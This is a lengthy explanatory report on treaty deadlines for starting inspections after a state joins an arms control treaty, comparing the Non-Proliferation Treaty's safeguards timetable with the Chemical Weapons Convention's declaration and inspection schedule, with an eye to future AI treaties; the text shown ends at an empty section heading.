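# Deadlines for putting inspections in place after a state joins an arms control treaty

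## From joining a treaty to the first inspection

In an arms control treaty, states accept limits on weapons, or on the materials and factories they could use to make them. Under some of these treaties, each state has to find out for itself whether the others comply. Others add verification, in which members declare what they hold and inspectors visit to check. A new member takes on the prohibitions on a definite day, but inspections rarely start then. The first one follows weeks, months or sometimes years later. Treaty drafters use deadlines to limit this delay, and the people now drafting treaties on artificial intelligence have to choose their own.

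Most of the experience comes from two inspectorates. One is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957 and is based in Vienna. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes the agency's dual mission as promoting and controlling the atom. Its inspectors check that members of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), other than the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The agency's system of reports, accounts and inspections is called safeguards.

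The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The OPCW conducts inspections, helps members that face chemical attack and gives them a forum for consultation, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's national authority for the convention (NACWC).

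### The steps

A state usually signs a treaty first. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, signing a treaty that is subject to ratification authenticates the text and shows a willingness to continue the treaty-making process, but does not make the treaty binding. Signing does create one duty under Article 18 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general rulebook for treaties between states, which forbids a signatory to defeat the treaty's object and purpose unless it has made clear that it will not join.

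Ratification is the act by which a signatory consents to be bound. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* describes the time between signature and ratification as an opportunity to win domestic approval and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can accede, which has the same legal effect in a single step and usually happens after the treaty is in force. An acceding state has no set period between signature and ratification in which to prepare, but it can still prepare before it accedes.

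A state joins by depositing a written instrument of consent with the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's papers. An early joiner may have to wait for enough other states to join before the treaty enters into force. If the treaty is already in force, the default rule in the Vienna Convention is that it enters into force for the new state on the day the state's consent takes effect, normally the day of deposit, unless the treaty provides otherwise. The treaty therefore enters into force later for these states than for its founding members, whose date is the treaty's own.

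Ireland's entry into the Chemical Weapons Convention shows how far apart these dates can be. The Irish Treaty Series' *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2000), the government's official print of the text, records that Ireland signed on 14 January 1993, deposited its ratification on 24 June 1996 and became bound on 29 April 1997, when the convention took effect for all its first members. Ireland therefore took 41 months to ratify after signing, then waited another ten for the convention to take effect. Throughout both periods, its only duty was not to defeat the convention's purpose.

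Once the treaty is in force for a state, the state must perform it in good faith. It may not excuse a failure to do so by citing its domestic law, or by saying that its parliament has not yet passed the statute needed to carry out the treaty.

The new member must then submit an initial declaration of the items and sites that the treaty covers. *Article III* of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires it to declare whether it has any chemical weapons and, if so, exactly where they are and how many. The NPT requires a non-nuclear-weapon state to first conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA inspects all nuclear material in the state's peaceful activities. The declaration, here called the initial report, falls due only after that agreement is in force. Under the IAEA's model for these agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States*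 (1972), the agreement takes effect on the day the IAEA receives the state's notice that it has met its own constitutional requirements. The state can therefore affect the timetable both at deposit and when it sends this notice.

A baseline inspection checks a state's declaration against what is on the ground. In the IAEA's system, this is one purpose of the "ad hoc" inspection, in which inspectors may go to any location where the initial report, or an inspection connected with it, indicates nuclear material. In the routine inspections that follow, they have access only to records and to agreed "strategic points" within facilities. The state and the IAEA settle those points in a working document, the Subsidiary Arrangements, and the IAEA's model agreement obliges them to make every effort to bring it into force within 90 days. Inspectors keep the wider access until the points are settled,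 so slow talks need not keep them out.

### Correct and complete

The IAEA's *Guidance for States Implementing Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols* (2016) calls a declaration correct if it accurately describes the types and quantities of material declared, and complete if it includes everything the state should have declared.

A baseline inspection is well suited to checking whether a state's list is correct, because inspectors can count, weigh and sample what is on it. Checking whether the list is complete is much harder, since the state under inspection supplies the list of places to visit. Carlson and colleagues write that in the early decades the IAEA thought its inspectors' methods could not detect a wholly separate secret programme. It also considered it politically unacceptable for inspectors to roam a country looking for hidden plants. States were expected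 to pass on whatever their own intelligence services found. Iraq took advantage of this by running a weapons programme outside the facilities it had declared, according to the Arms Control Association, a Washington research group.

The IAEA's Board of Governors confirmed in February 1992 that the agency has both the right and the obligation to verify that a state's declaration is complete. The tools for doing so came later, in the Additional Protocol, whose model text the Board approved in 1997. Liou explains in *Legally bound* that the protocol gives inspectors short-notice access to any building on a nuclear site and lets them take environmental samples at particular locations. However, the NPT does not oblige a state to conclude this further agreement. A state can therefore meet every deadline up to its first inspection while the IAEA still lacks its best tools for finding what the declaration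 omits.

### The verification gap

The verification gap is the time between the day a treaty's prohibitions bind a state and the day inspectors can first check its compliance. It exists because a prohibition requires only the state's consent, while inspections require more. A state with no chemical weapons, for example, complies with a ban on them immediately by carrying on as before.

Inspectors need much more, starting with a list of sites. A government often cannot compile one from what it already knows, because private firms, hospitals and universities may hold relevant material. Officials need a law that requires these organizations to report it. Under IAEA guidance on nuclear safeguards, the state should pass such laws, give an authority the legal power to apply them, and set up a national system to account for nuclear material. Operators have to measure what they hold, keep records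 and take a physical inventory. The Additional Protocol involves more of the government, because the state must also declare certain university research, which may fall under an education ministry, and mines, which a ministry of energy oversees.

Inspectors also need visas and immunities before they can gain access. Under the IAEA's model agreement, the state must consent to each inspector. It may object to a proposed inspector or to one already approved, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. Repeated refusals go to the Board only if they would impede inspections. Finally, the inspectorate must have enough trained people with the right equipment available to travel.

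This explains why there is a gap, but it does not justify any particular length. A state chooses the day on which it deposits its instrument and can do much of the domestic work beforehand. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act 1994*, for example, received assent on 25 February 1994, more than three years before the convention took effect. Any provision not already in operation was generally to start on the day the convention entered into force. The inspectorate can prepare less, because until it has a declaration it does not know how many sites it must visit or which specialists to send, and a government may be reluctant to hand over sensitive details before it has any rights under the treaty. Requiring a state to finish all its preparations before joining would shorten the gap, but it could also delay the day on which the prohibitions bind that state.

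Evidence can also be lost when inspections are delayed. Under Article 28 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty does not normally bind a state in relation to acts that took place, or situations that ended, before it entered into force for that state. The treaty would therefore cover a stockpile that still exists on that date but not one destroyed the week before. Inspectors who arrive a year later have to reconstruct what was there from the state's own records.

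### What a deadline is made of

Every deadline of this kind has a starting event, a length, an act the state must perform, and a consequence if it does not. Discussion tends to focus on the length, which is often the least informative part.

A deadline may run from the deposit of an instrument, entry into force for the state, or a later event such as the start of talks. Small differences in wording can affect how long a state has. The IAEA's model agreement requires the initial report within 30 days of the last day of the month in which the agreement takes effect. If an agreement takes effect in March, the report is due by 30 April, which gives the state 60 days from 1 March but only 30 from 31 March.

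A deadline may require a state to open talks, conclude an agreement, make declarations or admit inspectors. Only admitting inspectors ends the period between joining a treaty and the first inspection, and the best-known deadlines cover earlier steps. The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, in the text published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), allows eighteen months from the start of talks to the entry into force of a safeguards agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state 30 days to make its declarations after the convention enters into force for it.

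The consequences for missing a deadline are often the weakest part of the rules. Once a safeguards agreement is in force, the IAEA's Board can call on a state to take urgent action, and it can report the state to the United Nations if the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. Both powers come from the safeguards agreement, so they are of little use against a state that has not concluded one. General treaty law allows the other parties to suspend or terminate a treaty after a serious enough breach, but that would loosen the treaty's prohibition to punish a missed deadline.

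A hypothetical case shows how much the event that starts a deadline and the act it requires can matter. A state joins treaties A and B, and the prohibitions of both bind it from 1 January. Each treaty contains a 90-day deadline. Under treaty B, the state must first negotiate an inspection agreement, which takes fourteen months, and inspectors arrive 30 days after they receive the state's declaration.

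| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting event | Entry into force for the state: 1 January | Entry into force of the inspection agreement: 1 March of the next year |
| Length | 90 days | 90 days |
| Act required | Admit inspectors | Submit the initial declaration |
| Consequence of missing it | Loss of voting rights | None stated |
| First inspection | 1 April at the latest | 29 June of the next year |
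| Verification gap | At most 90 days | 544 days |

The state has met both deadlines. Of the 454 extra days under treaty B, 424 come from the later starting event and 30 from the lighter act. Cutting treaty B's deadline from 90 days to 30 would look strict but would only shorten the gap from 544 days to 484. The gap could also have been longer, because treaty B sets no time limit on the negotiations. The state would still have met both deadlines if the negotiations had taken five years.

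### Deadlines for disarmament

A verification deadline sets when inspectors can start to check. Many treaties also have disarmament deadlines, which set when a state must have got rid of something and can fall years after inspections begin. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Order of destruction*, a member with Category 1 weapons, the class that includes nerve agents, must start destroying them within two years of the convention's entry into force and finish within ten. It must destroy at least 1 per cent within three years and 20 per cent within five, so it can still hold four-fifths of its stock at the end of the fifth year and be on schedule.

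The long timetable for destruction makes the early baseline more important, because the percentages are meaningful only if the total has been verified. A state that declares only half of its weapons and destroys 20 per cent of that half appears to meet the five-year target, but it has destroyed only a tenth of its weapons.

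## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement

A state that has joined the NPT since the start of September 1970 must open talks with the IAEA by the day it joins, and then has eighteen months to bring a safeguards agreement into force. Only the treaty's first members had an extra 180 days to open talks, which gave them about twenty-four months in all. Summaries of the NPT often wrongly give every new member the extra 180 days.

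### Article III.4, clause by clause

The rule is in Article III.4 of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, reprinted in full by the International Peace Institute. Its first sentence requires non-nuclear-weapon members to conclude agreements with the IAEA, "either individually or together with other States". States that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 are exempt.

The 180-day period in the second sentence runs from the treaty's "original entry into force" on 5 March 1970, so it ended for every state on 1 September 1970. A state that deposited its instrument on 1 August 1970 had one month left.

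Under the third sentence, a state that deposits its instrument of ratification or accession after those 180 days must start talks no later than the day of deposit. Under Article IX.4, the treaty also enters into force for that state on that day, so the ban on acquiring nuclear weapons and the duty to negotiate begin together.

Article III.4 requires the safeguards agreement to enter into force within eighteen months of the start of talks. By then, the state and the IAEA must have agreed on a text, the IAEA's Board of Governors must have approved it, both sides must have signed it, and the state must have completed any steps its constitution requires. The first members had until 1 March 1972. A state that joins on 1 March 2027 will have until 1 September 2028.

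The eighteen months run from the start of talks, but the treaty does not define what counts as a start, so it is unclear whether a first letter to the IAEA would qualify. On a literal reading, the period never begins for a state that never opens talks. Such a state is already in breach of the third sentence, however, and it is sensible to count from the last day on which it could have opened talks on time. A state that opens talks well before it joins uses up some of its eighteen months before the treaty binds it.

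### The dispute over Euratom

The time limits came out of a dispute over who should inspect Western Europe. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, had been running nuclear inspections in its six member states for several years when the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT. Five of the six (West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg) would be joining as non-nuclear-weapon states, and they did not want IAEA inspectors to replace Euratom's. The Soviet Union would not accept Euratom's inspections on their own because it regarded them as allies checking one another.

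In early 1967 the United States proposed a compromise with a deadline. Euratom and the IAEA would have a three-year transition period to agree on how the IAEA would verify Euratom's work. If they did not agree, IAEA safeguards would apply automatically. The Euratom states objected to this provision, which became known as the guillotine clause. It would have given the IAEA an advantage in the talks, since the IAEA could have refused every compromise, waited for the deadline and got everything it wanted.

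The two superpowers could not settle the point that summer, so the identical treaty drafts they presented in August 1967 left Article III blank. Their drafts of January 1968 filled it with more or less the present text. The Euratom states won the right to negotiate as a group, and the drafters replaced the automatic cut-off with deadlines for starting and concluding talks, but specified no consequence if the talks failed.

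The Treaty of Tlatelolco, which made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone and opened for signature in February 1967, already allowed 180 days to open talks with the IAEA and eighteen months to finish them. The NPT's drafters probably took these figures from it. Unlike the NPT, Tlatelolco counts the 180 days from each state's own deposit, so every state that joins gets them. This may be why some people mistakenly think the NPT gives every joining state 180 days too.

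The first members had to open talks by 1 September 1970, but the IAEA's Board did not approve the model agreement until April 1971, which left less than eleven months before the eighteen-month deadline. Finland met the deadline with three weeks to spare, in February 1972.

The Euratom states signed the NPT but held back their ratifications while they negotiated a joint safeguards agreement with the IAEA, so that no deadline applied to them. They signed the agreement in April 1973 and deposited their ratifications in May 1975. The agreement entered into force in February 1977, almost four years after it was signed. That was more than three months past the eighteen-month deadline, counted from the deposits, but nobody penalised the states.

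### The same eighteen months in other treaties

Later nuclear treaties kept the eighteen-month deadline but changed the event that starts the clock. The regional ones are the treaties of Rarotonga (1985, the South Pacific), Bangkok (1995, Southeast Asia), Pelindaba (1996, Africa) and Semipalatinsk (2006, Central Asia). The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, or ban treaty, followed in 2017 and is open to every state.

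| Treaty | Talks must open | Agreement due |
|---|---|---|
| Tlatelolco | Within 180 days of the state's deposit | 18 months after talks open |
| NPT, late joiners | By the day of deposit | 18 months after talks open |
| Rarotonga and Pelindaba | No date | 18 months after entry into force for the state |
| Bangkok | No date | 18 months after entry into force for the state |
| Semipalatinsk | No date | 18 months after the treaty's own entry into force |
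| Ban treaty, Article 3 | Within 180 days of entry into force for the state | 18 months after entry into force for the state |

The ban treaty counts its time limit from the date it enters into force for the state, so a government cannot postpone the limit by failing to open talks, as it can under the NPT. A state may wait 180 days before it starts negotiating, but then it has only about a year left. Under Tlatelolco, the time allowed for starting talks and the time allowed for completing the agreement add up to roughly two years.

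The strength of the duty varies too. Members of the Rarotonga and Pelindaba zones must take "all appropriate steps" to have an agreement in force on time, which is a duty to try. Tlatelolco excuses a delay caused by unforeseen circumstances or force majeure. The Bangkok treaty requires a state to "conclude" an agreement within eighteen months but does not mention entry into force, so a state could argue that signing is enough. The Semipalatinsk treaty is the most demanding, since its five members must also bring an Additional Protocol into force by the same deadline.

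Article 4 of the ban treaty covers states that have, or recently had, nuclear weapons. A state that eliminates its arsenal before joining gets the same 180 days and eighteen months as other members. A state that joins while still armed must submit a plan for destroying its weapons within 60 days. It need not open talks on a safeguards agreement until it has carried out that plan, and it then has eighteen months. The treaty's members decided in 2022 that destruction may take up to ten years, so the agreement could come more than eleven years after the state joined. An international authority is supposed to verify the destruction, but the treaty leaves its members to designate one.

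The ban treaty also requires these states' agreements to give credible assurance that they have no undeclared nuclear material or activities. A member that never had nuclear weapons needs only the ordinary comprehensive agreement, but it must also keep any other safeguards obligations it had when the treaty took effect.

### From the agreement to the first inspection

The NPT's deadline ends when the safeguards agreement enters into force. After that, the state follows the agreement's own timetable, nearly all of which comes from the IAEA's 1972 model, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). For the state that joins on 1 March 2027 and uses all the time allowed, the dates would be as follows.

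| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit, and start of talks | Same day | 1 March 2027 |
| Agreement enters into force | 18 months | 1 September 2028 |
| State accepts the first inspectors | 30 days, if possible | 1 October 2028 |
| State sends its initial report | 30 days from the end of the month | 30 October 2028 |
| Subsidiary Arrangements enter into force | 90 days, or later if both sides agree | 30 November 2028 |
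| First ad hoc inspection | None | None |

The last row matters most for the verification gap. The model agreement allows the IAEA to make ad hoc inspections but sets no date for the first one. The IAEA must give the state at least a week's notice before inspecting to check an initial report. If it gave notice as soon as the report arrived, inspectors could be on site in the first half of November 2028, about twenty months after the prohibitions took effect. Negotiating the agreement would have taken almost nine-tenths of that time.

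A late initial report can delay every later step. The IAEA uses the report to draw up an inventory of all the nuclear material in the state, and may apply its procedures to the material in that inventory once the agreement enters into force. Without the report, inspectors making ad hoc inspections have no list of material to check and do not know which sites to visit.

The report must describe the situation on the last day of the month in which the agreement took effect. It leaves out material that has not been processed far enough. Safeguards under the model agreement do not apply to mining or ore processing, and the full procedures start only when uranium or thorium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, the process that raises the share of the uranium isotope used in reactors and bombs.

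The state must give the IAEA design information on existing facilities while the two discuss the Subsidiary Arrangements, but it has no separate deadline in days. The information covers each facility's purpose, capacity and layout, and how material flows through it. The IAEA may send inspectors to check that the facility matches the description. It then uses the design information to choose where to measure material and place seals and cameras.

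The Subsidiary Arrangements set the time limit for providing design information on new facilities. The standard version used to let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, when the plant might be almost finished. In 1992 the Board asked states to provide the information as soon as they decide to build.

After that, the state reports any change in its stock of material within 30 days of the end of the month in which it occurred, and reports again within 30 days of each physical stocktaking. A facility that holds or handles no more than five "effective kilograms" a year gets at most one routine inspection annually. The effective kilogram is a unit that weights uranium by its enrichment.

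If the IAEA considers this information insufficient, it may seek a special inspection, which can cover places beyond the usual access. It must first consult the state, and the state must agree to the extra access. The Board can demand urgent action even while the IAEA and the state are in dispute.

Whether eighteen months is too long depends on what a state could do in that time. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025), an annual report to its member states, describes how the agency plans inspections by estimating how long a state would take to complete each possible route to material for a weapon. The agency classes a route as near term if it would take two years or less. A state with a near-term route could therefore finish it, or come close, before the first inspector arrived, while still meeting every deadline. The NPT applies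 the same limit to states with no nuclear industry, where the delay carries little risk.

Some states have inspectors on their territory during the wait. Before the NPT, the IAEA inspected individual reactors and consignments of fuel under agreements with the states that supplied or received them. A new NPT member with an imported reactor may still have such an agreement, which the model agreement suspends only once the comprehensive one is in force. Until then, inspectors can monitor the imported reactor but have no right to inspect anything the state built for itself.

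### The Additional Protocol

The NPT does not require an Additional Protocol, so it sets no deadline for concluding one. A state may negotiate a protocol alongside its safeguards agreement, decades later, or not at all. As of 30 June 2025, the IAEA counted 47 states that had a safeguards agreement in force but no Additional Protocol.

Once a protocol is in force, the state must send its first declarations within 180 days and update them every year by 15 May. The declarations cover research, uranium mines and every building on the state's nuclear sites. Inspectors can then ask for access to a location at 24 hours' notice, or at two hours' notice for a building on a site they are already visiting.

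A state can shorten the wait by bringing both instruments into force on the same day. Timor-Leste did this in 2024, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA*, although it had joined the NPT in 2003. If the state in the example above did the same on 1 September 2028, its first declarations under the protocol would be due by 28 February 2029, almost exactly two years after it joined.

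Even then the IAEA needs time to judge whether the declarations are complete. If it finds that all the state's nuclear material, declared or not, has remained in peaceful use, it draws the "broader conclusion". The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), delivered to the IAEA's Board in June 2026, reported that 75 states had this conclusion. The IAEA was still evaluating another 63 that had both instruments in force. No deadline applies to that evaluation, much of which depends on years of consistent evidence.

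### Small quantities: phasing by size

Most states have very little nuclear material, and applying full safeguards to a few hospital sources would waste the time of both states and inspectors. In the 1970s the IAEA began to offer these states a small quantities protocol, an attachment to the safeguards agreement that suspends most of the agreement's working provisions. The state accepts the whole agreement, but monitoring is phased in according to how much material it holds, and most of the duties apply only once its holdings pass a limit.

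The limits are those below which the model agreement lets any state exempt material from safeguards: one kilogram of plutonium and enriched uranium combined, ten tonnes of natural uranium, and twenty tonnes each of thorium and the most heavily depleted uranium. Enriched uranium counts for less than its full weight, so the one-kilogram allowance would cover five kilograms of uranium enriched to 20 per cent, or 80 kilograms enriched to 5 per cent. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount needed for a first bomb. The allowance for natural uranium is less cautious because the IAEA's equivalent figure for that material is also ten tonnes, although the state would have to process it a great deal first.

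Under the original text, a state also had to have no nuclear material in a facility such as a reactor. If it met both conditions, it did not have to submit an initial report, and the IAEA gave up its right to inspect. The state had to tell the IAEA before it went over a limit, or six months before it brought nuclear material into a facility, so it could build most of a reactor before the six-month notice was due.

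A state qualified for the exemption by having little nuclear material, but the only evidence was the state's own word, which the exemption stopped anyone from checking. By 2005 the IAEA's leadership regarded this as a weakness in the whole safeguards system. Saudi Arabia made the issue more pressing that year by applying for a protocol with the original text. The Board approved it in June and changed the rules in September.

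The revised text again requires an initial report and restores the IAEA's right to make ad hoc and special inspections, so the IAEA can now check whether a state qualifies as a small one. Routine inspections remain suspended, which keeps the burden on small states lighter. A state no longer qualifies if it has a nuclear facility or has decided to build one, and it must tell the IAEA as soon as it makes that decision.

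The Board could not impose the change on states that already had the old protocol, because each protocol is an agreement between two parties. Each state had to consent through an exchange of letters, and some took twenty years. According to the IAEA, Cyprus, Mongolia, Oman, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, and Zambia amended their protocols in the year to June 2025. Saudi Arabia, which had been building a research reactor near Riyadh, gave up its protocol. That left 86 states with the revised text and 13 with the original. These 99 states are more than half of all states with comprehensive agreements.

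For years the IAEA kept drawing annual conclusions about the states with the original text, though on thin evidence. It has now stopped because it says too much time has passed since 2005. *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, a report by the Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad on the agency's statement for 2025, gives 190 states where the IAEA applied safeguards and 179 for which it reached a conclusion, which leaves 11 such states at the end of that year. A state can therefore have met the eighteen-month deadline while the IAEA is still unable to draw any conclusion about it.

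### When the eighteen months run out

Missing the deadline has no automatic consequences. The IAEA does not gain a right to inspect, and its Board does not gain the power to demand action, because both come only from the agreement that the state has failed to conclude. The NPT contains no penalty and created no secretariat or standing council that could impose one. Its members meet at review conferences every five years.

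The treaty does not suspend the benefits of membership for a state that misses the deadline. Article IV protects each member's right to peaceful nuclear energy if it acts "in conformity with Articles I and II", which cover the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons. That condition does not include Article III, which contains the safeguards duty.

Trade restrictions put some pressure on states to conclude an agreement, but they work best on those that already planned to cooperate. Under Article III.2, no member may supply a non-nuclear-weapon state with nuclear material, or with equipment specially designed to process or produce it, unless the material involved will be under safeguards. A government that wants to buy a power reactor therefore has a strong reason to conclude its agreement, while one that wants nothing from nuclear suppliers, or intends to build everything itself in secret,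 loses nothing by waiting.

The number of non-nuclear-weapon NPT members without an agreement in force has nonetheless fallen from 11 at the end of 2018. The IAEA counted three at the end of 2024, and there were still three a year later: Equatorial Guinea, Guinea and Somalia. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor also lists South Sudan, which was outside the NPT. In June 2026, the European Union noted that Guinea and Somalia had brought their agreements into force in the first half of that year. That would leave only Equatorial Guinea, whose agreement the IAEA's Board has already approved.

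Somalia ratified the NPT in March 1970, so its agreement was due by 1 March 1972 and came about 54 years late. That delay seems to have posed little danger, since Somalia had no nuclear industry to inspect. But the many harmless delays may together have done damage by making a missed deadline look like a clerical matter. North Korea joined in 1985 and had no agreement in force until 1992, and for years it was one of dozens of overdue states.

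The only regular consequence of missing the deadline is a line in the IAEA's annual safeguards statement. For the three states without agreements at the end of 2024, the agency reported that it "could not draw any safeguards conclusions". This is not an accusation, and the Board does not have to act on it. The IAEA would report the same thing about a state with no nuclear material and a state with a hidden weapons programme, because it cannot tell them apart until an agreement is in force.

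## The Chemical Weapons Convention: declarations within 30 days

The Chemical Weapons Convention itself gives OPCW inspectors their right of entry, so a new member has no inspection agreement to negotiate. The state must declare what they should inspect within 30 days after the convention enters into force for it. Article III sets this deadline for weapons and the plants that made them, and Article VI sets it for the civilian chemical industry.

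Under Article XXI, the convention enters into force for a late joiner on the thirtieth day after deposit. Its declarations are due 30 days after that, or 60 days after deposit. The Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, lists the dates for every member on its page *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use*. Tonga, for example, acceded on 29 May 2003 and became bound on 28 June. The extra month does not lengthen the verification gap, because the prohibitions do not yet bind the state.

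The founding members had less time. The convention took effect for all 87 of them on 29 April 1997, so their declarations were due by 29 May. Six states that deposited their instruments on 28 April had 31 days between deposit and deadline. Cuba deposited its instrument one day later, so it counted as a late joiner and had 60 days. Montenegro inherited its membership on the day it became independent, 3 June 2006, but did not deposit its notice of succession until 23 October. On a literal count, its declarations were due on 3 July, more than three months before it confirmed its membership.

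### What a state must declare

Under Article III of the text published by the OPCW, a state must declare every chemical weapons plant it has had since 1 January 1946, along with any weapons or production equipment it has transferred or received since then. It must also list laboratories and test sites built mainly to develop such weapons, name the chemicals it holds for riot control, and provide a general plan for destroying any weapons and weapons plants. It may leave out weapons buried on its territory before 1977 that are still buried, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985.

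This makes up for some of the evidence a state can destroy before it joins. A state that had already got rid of its stockpile would still have to declare the plant that made the weapons, and inspectors could ask what the plant had produced.

The duty covers any place under the state's jurisdiction or control, which is not always the same as its territory. When Cuba ratified, it refused responsibility for the Guantánamo naval base, saying it did not know whether the United States kept chemical weapons there.

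For most members the civilian declaration is the larger job. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers those with little or no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas. Schedule 2 covers chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which is used to make plastics. A state must also list ordinary plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals, because some of these plants could switch to weapons production. *Declaration Requirements of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tanzman and Kellman, 2000), a paper for a seminar in Beijing, sets out what each category involves. A Schedule 1 facility needs a detailed technical description. For a Schedule 2 plant, the state reports the quantities the plant made, processed or used. For a Schedule 3 plant, the name, location and main activities are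 enough.

The amount that obliges a state to declare a plant is usually lower than the amount that exposes the plant to routine inspection:

| Type of plant | Declare above (per year) | Inspect above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | 10 kg, 1 tonne or 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes of one containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

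The OPCW therefore knows about many plants that it has no routine right to visit. The convention phases inspections by size, as the IAEA's small quantities protocol does, but it has never excused a state from making an initial declaration. Even a state with no chemical weapons or chemical industry must file one, though Tanzman and Kellman note that it may never have to file another.

### Why inspectors need no further agreement

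The convention itself includes the inspection procedures, in its Verification Annex. The NPT's drafters left these procedures to later agreements between each state and the IAEA. The chemical convention's negotiators spent much of the 1980s and early 1990s settling them in Geneva. Each state that joins must accept them as written, so a government that objects to a procedure can only stay out.

The Annex also deals with practical obstacles to inspectors entering a country. The OPCW sends each new member a list of its inspectors, and the state has 30 days to reject any of them in writing. Those it does not reject count as accepted, whereas the IAEA needs the state's consent to each inspector. The state must give accepted inspectors multiple-entry visas valid for at least two years. Within 30 days of entry into force, it must also name the airports or other points where inspection teams may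 arrive.

The convention opened for signature in January 1993, more than a decade after serious talks began, and took effect four years later. Negotiators settled its inspection terms once, for all members, before the chemical prohibitions bound anyone, whereas each NPT member has to negotiate its own inspection agreement.

Under Article IX, any member state may request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, whether or not that state has declared it. The OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states, can block the request within twelve hours by a three-quarters majority. The inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, but it may not turn the inspectors away.

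The right to request a challenge inspection applies from the day the convention enters into force for a state. Another member could request one that day, so the verification gap is legally close to zero. But no member is known to have requested one since 1997, so in practice the gap lasts at least until the state makes its declaration. Governments may fear retaliation or the embarrassment of finding nothing. It is hard to say whether an unused power deters anyone.

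### When inspections start

The Annex sets different start dates for different sites. The table applies them to a state that deposits its instrument on 1 January 2027, becomes bound by the convention on 31 January, and submits its declaration on the last permitted day, 2 March.

| Type of site | Start of inspections | Date in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons stores | Promptly after the declaration | March 2027 |
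| Former weapons plants | 90 to 120 days after entry into force for the state | 1 to 31 May 2027 |
| Schedule 1 facilities | Promptly after the declaration | March 2027 |
| Schedule 2 plants | Within a year of the declaration | By 2 March 2028 |
| Schedule 3 plants | Any time after the declaration | From March 2027, with no latest date |
| Other chemical plants | Any time after the declaration | From March 2027, with no latest date |

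Inspectors visit sites in order of danger, starting with weapons stores. Once the state has declared its weapons, it may move them only to a destruction plant. It must give inspectors access to its former weapons plants as soon as it has declared them, but it has 90 days to shut them down. The initial inspection comes just after that deadline, so that inspectors can confirm that production has stopped and seal the equipment.

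"Promptly" is vague, though the treaty sets most of its other deadlines in days. The wording worked well enough in 1997, when inspectors were visiting declared weapons sites by June. A state could do little to exploit the vagueness, because the OPCW decides when to send a team.

The founding members had a longer phase-in for industry inspections. Under the Annex, the OPCW was to make its first visit to each Schedule 2 plant preferably within three years after the convention entered into force. Inspections of the other chemical plants were to wait until the start of the fourth year, 29 April 2000, unless the members decided otherwise. The delay was a compromise between governments that wanted to inspect ordinary chemical plants and governments that thought this a waste of effort. It also gave the new organisation time to gain experience at the more dangerous sites first.

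That delay ran from the convention's entry into force, not from the date each state joined, so later joiners had less time. Kazakhstan became bound on 22 April 2000 and had one week. Sixty-one of the 193 members in the Dutch database joined after the fourth year began and had no delay. Inspectors could visit these states' ordinary chemical plants as soon as the states declared them. Their Schedule 2 plants were due a first inspection within one year of declaration, compared with up to about three years for founding members' plants. The phase-in was meant to help the inspectorate more than the states, and the inspectorate did not need it again for late joiners.

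Limits on the number of visits still give some relief to a late joiner with a large industry. Each year, the OPCW may carry out at most three inspections of Schedule 3 and other chemical plants in any one state, plus 5 per cent of the number of such plants declared, up to a total of 20. A state that declares 100 plants can expect at most eight visits a year, so reaching them all would take more than twelve years. With 1,000 plants, it would take fifty. The OPCW chooses plants partly at random, so an operator cannot know whether its plant will be inspected in the first year, later or not at all.

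### Facility agreements

The convention uses separate facility agreements, but they come after the right to inspect. Each covers one site and specifies which areas and records inspectors will see, what equipment they may bring, how they will take samples and how they will protect the operator's trade secrets.

The state and the OPCW must complete a facility agreement for every weapons store, former weapons plant and Schedule 1 facility within 180 days of the treaty's entry into force for the state, which is 30 July 2027 in the example. Plants that destroy weapons have a separate timetable. A Schedule 2 plant needs an agreement within 90 days of the end of its first inspection, unless the state and the OPCW both think it unnecessary. Schedule 3 and other plants need one only if the state asks.

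Inspectors gather material for the agreement during the initial inspection, so they have usually visited the site before there is a text to sign. A state therefore gains little by dragging out the talks, as with the IAEA's Subsidiary Arrangements. The agreements also change as sites do. The OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records modifications to the arrangement for an Australian defence laboratory in Melbourne that handles Schedule 1 chemicals.

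### One state, two treaties

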